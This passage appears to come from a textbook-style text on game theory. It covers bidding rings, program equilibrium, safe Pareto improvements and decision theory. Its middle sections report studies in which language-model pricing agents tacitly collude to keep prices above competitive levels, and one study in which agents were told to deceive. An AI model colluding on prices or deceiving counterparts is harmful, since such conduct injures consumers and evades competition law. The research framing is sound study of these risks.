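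Outsiders' responses can also help a group. When firms set prices for similar but not identical products, a firm usually does best to charge more if its rivals charge more. If two of them raise their prices, the others tend to follow, so a test that holds the others' prices fixed underestimates what the pair can gain.

### Bidding rings

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, so bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid. This makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, but a group of bidders can sometimes still gain by changing their bids together.

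Suppose a painting is worth 100 to Ann, 80 to Bob and 50 to Carol. If all three bid truthfully, Ann wins, pays 80 and gains 20. If Bob agrees to bid nothing, Ann pays 50 instead, so the seller gets 30 less and Ann has 30 more to share with Bob.

Without a payment to Bob, truthful bidding would pass Aumann's test against this move, because Bob gets zero either way. In a series of auctions, he and Ann could both gain without paying each other by taking turns to win.

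Unlike Cournot's firms, Bob has no reason to break the agreement by bidding for the painting himself. Ann still bids 100, so he could win only by paying 100 for something worth 80 to him. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the agreement is harder to sustain because Ann would want to bid just above 50. Bob could then outbid her and make a profit of almost 30.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

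Two firms that compete repeatedly can keep prices high by punishing price cuts, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Competition authorities worry that pricing software might learn to do this without anyone intending it.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested programs that used Q-learning, a method that tries actions and estimates how much each earns in the long run. Two such programs set prices for similar products. They could not communicate, but they settled on prices above the one-round equilibrium. If one cut its price, both charged less for several rounds and then gradually returned to the high price. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) note in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that learning to do this took about 1.5 million rounds, too many to be practical for most firms.

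Many other learning methods do not collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard methods in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices.

Language models can set prices from a written instruction, without such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano's. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions told it to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperating.

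The agents quickly reached prices above the equilibrium price of 1.47, and how far above depended on seemingly harmless wording in their instructions. One version added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more of the product, and prices averaged 1.69. Another version, which repeated that the agent should protect profitability, led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, the price that would maximize the firms' joint profit. When Fish and colleagues reran the second version in 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, prices averaged 1.79.

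The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in their plans contained that phrase, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Fish and colleagues therefore reset the simulation to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is much better evidence than the notes alone.

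The wording of the instructions also mattered when the agents bid against each other in a first-price auction for an item worth the same to both. In the one-round equilibrium, both bid the full value and make no profit. The agents came close to this when their instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often. When the instructions pointed out that lower bids bring higher profits, each agent's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value.

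### When prices stay high

Real competitors may use different models, have different goals and see different data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several such differences with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. "Patient" agents were told to maximize long-term profit, and "short-sighted" agents were told to maximize short-term profit.

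| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
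| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Collusion eventually became harder to sustain as the number of sellers grew, although three sellers reached higher prices than two.

Patience had less effect in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Telling agents that profit now is better than profit later left the average price almost unchanged, at 1.685. Those agents mentioned price wars more often than agents who weren't told this, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future. The instruction was also much weaker than telling an agent to be short-sighted.

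Some AI models can keep prices high in a market with four sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four firms for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four providers. When all four firms used the same model, Claude agents captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini agents 72 percent and DeepSeek agents 24 percent. GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers.

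Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices, but it affected how profits were divided. Gemini usually started with the highest price and kept it high, while DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and earned more. This resembles the three-firm example above, in which the firm that did not restrain itself earned the most. The firm that leads a price increase may therefore not be the one that benefits most, which makes it harder to assign blame.

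The information an agent receives seems to matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw a full record of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round. When they received only summaries and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, competition drove prices down to near cost. In tests that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary had the largest effects. This makes sense if high prices depend on noticing and responding to a rival's price cut.

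The best evidence outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Lee cites a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

It is less clear that firms would choose programs that collude. Luo and colleagues modeled this choice as a game in which each firm picks a trained program and a rule for adapting it during a limited number of rounds. When firms had equal costs, every type of program they tested had at least one equilibrium with high prices. Unequal costs and shorter games made collusion among Q-learning programs much weaker.

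### Agents that choose output

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language models play Cournot's game. Their version matches the two-firm example above with every quantity divided by eight. Each firm produces 5 units in equilibrium, but their joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75.

Agents based on Gemini settled at the equilibrium when instructed to consider only the current round. When encouraged to cooperate, two agents each cut their output from 5 to 3.75 within five rounds. When the researchers made one produce 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first had cut its output again. Cooperation broke down near the end of the game. With more than two agents, it also failed if they saw only total output.

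This is weak evidence that agents collude without prompting. In a related bidding game, the cooperative instructions explained the benefit of joint restraint and told agents to signal, match and punish, which is close to telling them to collude.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, gave their GPT-4 agents less guidance. The agents chose output and investment and had to infer from the results how the market worked. In nine runs with two equal firms, average prices ranged from 10 percent to more than 80 percent above the equilibrium level. The agents could evidently find the equilibrium, since they reached it against programs that always chose their most profitable output given the rival's last move.

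In three runs with five firms of different sizes, prices were 12 to 32 percent above equilibrium. The four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium output. The smallest, with 5 percent of the market, produced more, and its profit reached more than twice the equilibrium level. Like the third firm in the merger example, it benefited because the other firms limited their output.

### Law and regulation

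Competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, as Lee notes, and programs that learn to keep prices high may never make one. Authorities have more to act on if shared software passes information between competitors. Keppo and colleagues describe the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, as an attempt to stop information-sharing that makes coordination possible. Firms also cannot expect to escape responsibility by blaming their software. In May 2026, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal enforcement, quoted by Fish and colleagues, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

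*Institutional AI* (2026) compares two remedies for collusion in a Cournot market run by language models. According to Lee's summary, prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but an outside system of enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect may depend on the model and the wording.

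Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the agents of the two largest firms with programs that maximized profit given the other firms' latest output. The remaining three agents then produced close to their equilibrium amounts, and the price fell almost to the equilibrium level. This change works by removing any restraint the two largest firms might show towards their competitors.

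## Programs that read each other's code

Firms that agree to limit their output have to guess whether their rivals will keep to the agreement. They would not need to guess if each firm handed its decision to a computer program and the programs could read each other's code before acting. Tennenholtz studied such games in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

Each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and returns an action. The players then get the payoffs for those two actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other keeps theirs.

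### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Ariel Rubinstein had described the same program earlier, starting with McAfee in 1984. Researchers now call it CliqueBot. The next table compares it with programs that always cooperate or always defect, using the same payoffs as before.

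| | CliqueBot | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Always C** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Always D** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects, and Bob gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable against a change by either player alone, even though the game has only one round. It is also a strong equilibrium, because no outcome gives both players more than 2.

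Defecting would still earn Bob an extra point if Ann's action stayed the same. But Nash's condition now keeps Ann's program fixed instead of her action, and the program's action changes when Bob's program does. The payoffs are the same as in the game with a mediator, with CliqueBot replacing delegation, but here no third party acts for the players.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares only text. If Bob's copy contains one extra space, both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) warns that a population of such programs would split into incompatible cliques that defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to decide in advance which ones to trust.

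### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues instead study programs that reason about what the other program will do. The simplest, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This condition looks circular, and mutual defection seems as consistent with it as mutual cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which outcome occurs. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system of mathematics can prove, about some statement, "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself.

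Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

1. If this statement has a proof, then there is a proof that each FairBot cooperates.
2. Each FairBot searches for exactly such a proof about the other, so each would find it and cooperate.
3. The statement is therefore true if it has a proof. This follows from the programs' code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove the statement itself. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

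The result changes if each program instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. The same argument, applied to the statement "both programs defect", then shows that both will defect. This is a worse result than FairBot's, even though the rule sounds more generous.

As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player facing FairBot therefore cannot get more than 2, and two FairBots form a program equilibrium. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages.

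FairBot gets 2 against a program that always cooperates, though it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take this gain. Like FairBot, it cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, but it must also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass this second test, but an unconditional cooperator fails it, so PrudentBot defects against it. The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system, which assumes that the system used for the first proof is consistent. Without that assumption, PrudentBot could not prove that a program like itself will find no proof that a constant defector cooperates, and will therefore defect.

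No program is best against every opponent, since someone could always write an opponent that defects only against that program. The best program to submit therefore depends on what the other players are likely to submit.

A real program must also stop searching for proofs at some point. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved that two programs whose searches are limited to proofs of a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since put the theory of such limited programs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

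### Cooperating by simulation

A program could run the other program to see what it does, instead of looking for a proof. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple remedy, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends once a program in it cooperates outright. Every program earlier in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a chain contains 20 program runs on average.

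Suppose that Ann uses this program, while Bob submits one that defects against it with probability $d$. Ann's program then defects with probability $(1-\varepsilon)d$. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, Bob gains one point by defecting and loses two when Ann defects, so his expected payoff is

$$2 + d - 2(1-\varepsilon)d = 2 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)d.$$

Bob cannot gain by defecting if $\varepsilon \le 1/2$. If he always defects and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, he gets 1.1 instead of 2.

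Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. The probability of another simulation, $1-\varepsilon$, has to be at least one half, just as the probability of another round did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Simulation works without analyzing the other program's code, and it treats two programs alike if they behave alike. The drawback is a small risk of exploitation, because Ann's program sometimes cooperates with one that always defects.

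The method also has a problem with three players. If each program simulates the other two with probability $1-\varepsilon$, it starts an average of $2-2\varepsilon$ new simulations. For small $\varepsilon$ this is nearly two, so the number of simulations keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) presents programs that use a shared source of random numbers to handle games with more than two players. It also proves that without shared randomness, simulation cannot produce every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

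### The choice among equilibria returns

All these results concern Nash equilibria in the choice of programs, and some of those equilibria are still bad. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by submitting a different one. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when players submit programs that just play those strategies.

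Two players whose programs always defect could agree to submit CliqueBot instead, and neither would then back out, so always defecting is not a coalition-proof equilibrium. They would have to agree on CliqueBot's exact text. FairBot removes that requirement, but both players would still have to switch to a program that responds to cooperation.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs, similar to the one for repeated games. A program equilibrium can produce the payoffs of any mixed-strategy profile that gives each player at least their minmax payoff. All players submit the same program, which contains the intended strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the texts match, the programs play the intended strategies. If one player's text differs, the others' programs hold that player to the minmax payoff.

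In the prisoner's dilemma, one such plan has Ann cooperate half the time and Bob always cooperate. Ann's expected payoff is 2.5 and Bob's is 1. Bob would get no more than 1 by submitting a different program, so this is an equilibrium, and it is Pareto-efficient. Ann prefers it to mutual cooperation and Bob doesn't, so even if the players rule out every inefficient equilibrium, they still have to bargain over which efficient one to play.

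The theorem also covers harmful outcomes. In the game with one hundred dials, programs could hold the temperature at 99 degrees in a single round if each were written to choose 100 whenever another program's text differs from its own. As in the repeated game, this threat would deter one prisoner from submitting a program that chooses 30, but not two prisoners acting together, because Tennenholtz's construction deters only unilateral deviations.

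### Strong equilibria in other games

In the post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma*, Mennen asks whether proof-based programs can provide stability against groups in every game. They can in the prisoner's dilemma, where FairBot and PrudentBot form a strong equilibrium.

Reading code does not make the division game, which Mennen describes with three pirates and ten coins, stable against joint changes. Some pair can still gain by switching to programs that name a better division for both. The third pirate's program can read the new code but has no way to punish the pair, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma reading code creates stability because each program can punish the other.

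Matching pennies no longer has a Nash equilibrium when the players must use proof-based programs that cannot randomise. Mennen proves that for any finite list of such programs, a single program can beat them all. A player can choose a program at random, but nearly all the probability must fall on a finite list, so the opponent can win almost every time. Since both players can do this, no pair of choices is stable. Nash's existence theorem does not apply because there are infinitely many programs to choose from. If programs can toss coins, two that each show heads half the time are again an equilibrium.

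Mennen also considers a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets so much that taking turns to exploit each other beats mutual cooperation. For example, if the lone defector gets 6 and the other payoffs stay the same, taking turns gives each player an average of 3 instead of 2. Programs can arrange this even in a single round. Ann picks at random between programs A1 and A2, and Bob picks between B1 and B2:

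| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | Ann defects, Bob cooperates | Bob defects, Ann cooperates |
| **A2** | Bob defects, Ann cooperates | Ann defects, Bob cooperates |

Exactly one player defects in every case, and each is equally likely to be the one who defects. This simple version is not an equilibrium, because Bob would do better to submit a program that always defects. Mennen constructs an equilibrium with the same average payoff, but proves that players can do better than mutual cooperation in equilibrium only if there is no limit on how complex their programs may be. Whether every game has a Pareto-efficient equilibrium among programs that can randomise was left open.

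### Safe Pareto improvements

Having several efficient equilibria does not much help players who cannot agree on one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the problem with the game of chicken. If each driver expects to go straight while the other swerves, neither will see a fair coin toss over who goes straight as an improvement. In the version above, each would expect 7 and would even reject an agreement that both swerve, which pays each driver 6. They may then crash and get 0 each.

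Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, suppose that each player, called a principal, leaves the decision to a delegate. A safe Pareto improvement is a joint change in the delegates' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as without the change. The principals do not have to predict how the delegates will play.

In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or refrain, and each can send an army or not. A country that sends an army can invade one that doesn't, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the other country −5. Sending an army is therefore always better. But if both countries send armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

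The safe improvement is to tell both delegates to leave the army at home, but to reward them as if a clash without armies were as bad as a war.

| Who demands the desert | Countries' payoffs with armies | Delegates' rewards under the new instructions | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
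| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same strategic problem as before. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. For example, suppose each delegate would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, as in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. The chance of war is then 1/16, so the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

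Each country's instruction must apply only if the other country gives the matching one, because a country that disarmed alone could lose 5. Programs that read each other's code can impose this condition, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that safe improvements can be program equilibria.

The argument depends on two assumptions about the delegates:

- **They ignore strictly dominated strategies.** Removing options that are always worse than another does not change how they play.
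- **They play equivalent games in the same way.** If two games differ only in the names of the strategies and the scale of the payoffs, the delegates make corresponding choices.

The second assumption seems reasonable for delegates who care only about their rewards, but it is more doubtful for delegates who care about their own country and know that a clash is now harmless. Such delegates might demand the desert more often, and the other country could end up with less than under the old instructions.

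If there are several safe improvements, the principals may also disagree about which one to adopt. Finding one can be hard, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that under their assumptions even deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete.

Several later proposals change how the improvement works. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs first work out what they would do by default. If the result is inefficient, they replace it with one that is better for both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises, such as not using certain actions, that players can check by watching the game, without reading code.

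Their 2026 paper has the players write down "dare" or "swerve" on paper. A binding agreement then turns the two words into actions and payments. In one version of chicken, a payoff of $v$ becomes $v/2 + 2.5$:

| Result | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
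| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff changes by the same formula, so the players should choose their words as they would have chosen their actions. The extra points come from another option, in which the second player concedes and the payoffs are 8 and 0. The second player would never concede without compensation, but the total of 8 is larger than the total of 6 they get in the original game when at least one player swerves. For example, if the first player dares and the second swerves, the agreement has the second player concede and the first pay 3, which gives them 5 and 3.

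### Tournaments and language models

Early attempts to have programs analyse each other's code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Language models can now read such code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. GPT-4o Mini's accuracy on the original code rose from 49 to 80 percent when the model reasoned step by step.

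This is easier than deciding how to respond to a program that is also analysing yours. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

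The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage, and much less after that. The agents kept adapting, and a separate model classified only 9.9 percent of later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs like tit for tat, which respond to past moves. The cooperation in this experiment is weak evidence for program equilibrium because repetition can explain much of it.

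The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection, with higher-paid agents becoming more common, the prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, either all cooperative agents or all deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their own payoff took over from every starting mixture, even though the agents could read each other's code.

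Glass replaced the code with short written descriptions of each strategy. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' descriptions and judged what one player's strategy implied. That player then either shared a sum equally or took all of it. Each of the nine strategies played against all nine, including a copy of itself.

| Strategy | Shared with | Received a share from |
|---|---|---|
| Share only with those who would share with you | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
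| Share only with cooperators who are not too generous | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Always share | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Always take | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The first strategy in the table scored highest of the nine, and the second came close. Always taking came last, because only the strategy that always shares gave it anything. Always sharing came second to last, because several strategies took from it or punished it for rewarding those who always take.

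The first strategy is circular in the same way as FairBot playing against itself, because its rule is consistent with both sharing and taking. The model chose sharing without any proof. Such judgements can still be right when differences in wording would defeat CliqueBot, but they can also be wrong. A player who is misread stands to lose a lot in this game, because receiving a share is worth about five times what the giver loses.

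Glass wrote the strategies for this test, and one model interpreted them all. Real players might use different models that interpret the same description differently, and a player might publish a description that does not match their behavior.

### How transparent real agents are

Most AI agents are much less transparent than program equilibrium assumes. Duclaux and colleagues point out that people can often send questions to a deployed model without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Agents may know little more about each other than that they come from the same company or family of models.

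Access to the weights would not be enough for FairBot either. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation avoids this problem, but each player must be able to run the other's agent, and that agent must behave the same way in simulation as in the real game.

Agents come closer to the assumption if they hand the decision to a short program, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. The other side then has to understand only that program, but it also needs some guarantee that the program it has read will make the actual move. An agent that could override its program after the exchange would be free to defect.

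Partial information about the other program may still help players cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over what the other program might be, instead of its exact code. The distribution can range from identifying the other program with certainty to being the same whatever the opponent submits, which is equivalent to the original game. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that remained under selection for payoff.

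## Players who reason alike or as a team

Even players who cannot read each other's code may know that they think alike. Suppose the two players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma are exact copies of one reasoner. They cannot communicate, but because they face identical situations, any reasoning that leads one to cooperate leads the other to cooperate too.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing their choice while the other does not. Exact copies never choose differently, so they either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether a player should still consider the outcomes where one cooperates and the other defects when choosing.

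### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that if a problem has a correct answer, equally rational players will all find it, just as they would all get the same answer to a sum. Each should therefore assume that the others will choose the same way, and pick whatever is best when everyone picks it. Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational, and they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

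In some games, superrational players would randomize. Take the version of the dilemma in which a lone defector gets 6 and the other payoffs stay the same. If both players cooperate with probability $p$, each tossing their own coin, each expects

$$2p^2 + 6p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 4p - 3p^2.$$

Each player's expected payoff is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is about 2.33. Each would expect 3 if exactly one of them defected and both were equally likely to be the defector, but copies have no way to choose which of them defects.

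Real people are much less alike. Hofstadter asked 20 friends to play a prisoner's dilemma in which each made a single choice that counted against all the others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated.

### The evidential calculation

Evidential decision theory also covers players who are similar but not identical. Its supporters judge an action by the results they would expect if they learned that they had taken it. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will match her choice with probability $q$, whichever choice she makes. Her expected payoffs are

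$$\text{C: } 2q, \qquad \text{D: } 3(1-q) + q = 3 - 2q.$$

Cooperating is better if $q > 3/4$. At $q = 0.9$, for example, it is worth 1.8, and defecting is worth 1.2.

Whether Ann does better by cooperating depends on how much more likely Bob is to cooperate if she does, not on how likely he is to cooperate overall. Suppose she thinks he will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.8 if she does not. Cooperating is still worth 1.8, but defecting is now worth 2.6. Ann gives up one point by cooperating, and Bob's cooperation is worth two points to her, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that he cooperates is more than 0.5 higher when she does.

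### Newcomb's problem and the causal reply

In a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem. The prediction does not have to come before your choice, as long as you cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, if the million depends on some process that could be used to predict your choice. One such process is to put a replica of you in the same situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica of a prisoner, though perhaps a poor one, is the other prisoner. Two people are in a prisoner's dilemma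 if each gets a million if and only if the other declines a thousand.

The replica does not have to predict very accurately. Let $r$ be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Lewis shows that the evidential calculation favors declining the thousand if the probability of a correct prediction, averaged over the two possible choices, is greater than $(1+r)/2$. With these sums of money, the threshold is only 50.05 percent. In the matrix used here, defecting adds one point and the other player's cooperation adds two, so $r = 1/2$ and the threshold is again 3/4.

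Yet Lewis would defect however alike the players were. This is the answer of causal decision theory, whose supporters judge an action only by what it brings about. Let $p$ be the probability that Bob cooperates. Ann cannot affect it, so the same $p$ belongs in both calculations:

$$\text{C: } 2p, \qquad \text{D: } 1 + 2p.$$

Ann gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the probability $p$ that Bob cooperates. This is the usual dominance argument. The evidential calculation instead sets the probability that Bob cooperates at $q$ if Ann cooperates and $1-q$ if she defects. Causal decision theorists object that this treats Ann's choice as a cause of Bob's cooperation, when it is only evidence of it.

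The causal argument for defecting applies even when Ann and Bob are exact copies. If Bob is going to cooperate, Ann would get 3 by defecting. Evidential decision theorists reply that nobody facing a copy gets that 3, since cooperators get 2 and defectors get 1. Lewis accepts the corresponding point about Newcomb's problem, that people who decline the thousand will probably get the million, but he does not think this makes declining the thousand rational.

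*Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, cites a 2020 survey of 1,071 philosophers in which 39 percent favored taking both boxes and 31 percent favored taking only one.

### Decisions as the output of a procedure

Leslie (1991) imagines a universe in which everyone has an exact double in the other half. If you want a bird killed over there, you only have to throw a stone at one here, because your double is certain to do the same. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and argues that it is as good as true causation for getting things done.

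Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, turns this idea into a general rule. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure, and two copies of the procedure give the same output, as two calculators do. Under the theory, Ann should therefore consider what would happen if her procedure produced "cooperate" wherever it ran. Against an exact copy she would get 2, compared with 1 if it produced "defect".

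Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory when choices match for some reason other than a shared decision procedure. Suppose surveys found that people born in the same month nearly always chose alike, although they reasoned in unrelated ways. With no better information, an evidential decision theorist might cooperate with someone who shared their birth month. A functional decision theorist would defect, because the other person's choice does not come from the same procedure.

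This is hard to apply to ordinary people, who rarely follow identical procedures. There is no agreed way to measure how much two similar procedures depend on each other. It is also unclear what it means to suppose that a fixed procedure gives an answer other than its actual one, which is a little like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13. Players can also be wrong about whether their choices are connected. If Bob would cooperate with anyone, Ann gains nothing by treating his choice as dependent on hers.

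### Whether the argument from twins is a fallacy

In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore holds that the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma is trivially correct and that attempts to refute it are fallacious. He recalls being asked as a child what would happen if everybody behaved badly, and his reply is "I am not everybody; I am just me". In his review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he attributes what he calls the "Symmetry Fallacy" to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

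The objection is serious. If two rational players will choose alike, they will both cooperate or both defect, but it does not follow that each can pick whichever of these they prefer. If defecting is rational, both will defect, and their similarity gives neither a reason to do anything else. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, wants to show that cooperation can be rational, but also finds the argument from symmetry too quick because it assumes its conclusion.

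But if the players cannot choose differently from each other, they are not in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Their only choice is between 2 each and 1 each, and 2 each is clearly better.

Someone who writes one program and runs it as both players causes both actions, so even a causal decision theorist would write a program that cooperates. But if Ann and Bob write their programs separately and the programs cannot read each other, each does better by writing one that defects.

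The hard case is an exact copy that already exists and has to choose now. The argument for cooperating seems stronger here, because exact copies choose alike and so neither can get the extra point on which the dominance argument relies. Defecting is much easier to defend between people who are merely similar, since few strangers' choices are linked closely enough to pass even the evidential test.

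### Dependency equilibria

Spohn proposes an equilibrium concept for players who believe that their choices are linked. Let $\pi(b \mid a)$ be the probability that the other player chooses $b$, given that this player chooses $a$. In a correlated equilibrium, for every action $a$ that the player might take and every alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_b \pi(b \mid a)\,u(a,b) \ \ge\ \sum_b \pi(b \mid a)\,u(a',b).$$

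In a dependency equilibrium, the condition is

$$\sum_b \pi(b \mid a)\,u(a,b) \ \ge\ \sum_b \pi(b \mid a')\,u(a',b).$$

The two definitions differ only by one prime mark on the right. A player who considers switching to $a'$ keeps the same beliefs about the other player in a correlated equilibrium, but in a dependency equilibrium those beliefs change along with the action.

For example, these probabilities form a dependency equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma:

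| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **D** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

A player who cooperates expects the other to do so with probability 3/4, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5. A player who defects expects the other to cooperate with probability 1/4, which also gives 1.5, so neither action is better.

Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium too. If nobody ever defects, it is unclear what a defector should expect, so Spohn considers beliefs in which defection has a tiny probability. Suppose the players nearly always both cooperate and very occasionally both defect. A player who defects then does so only when the other defects too, and gets 1 instead of 2. The same method shows that any pair of actions is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does.

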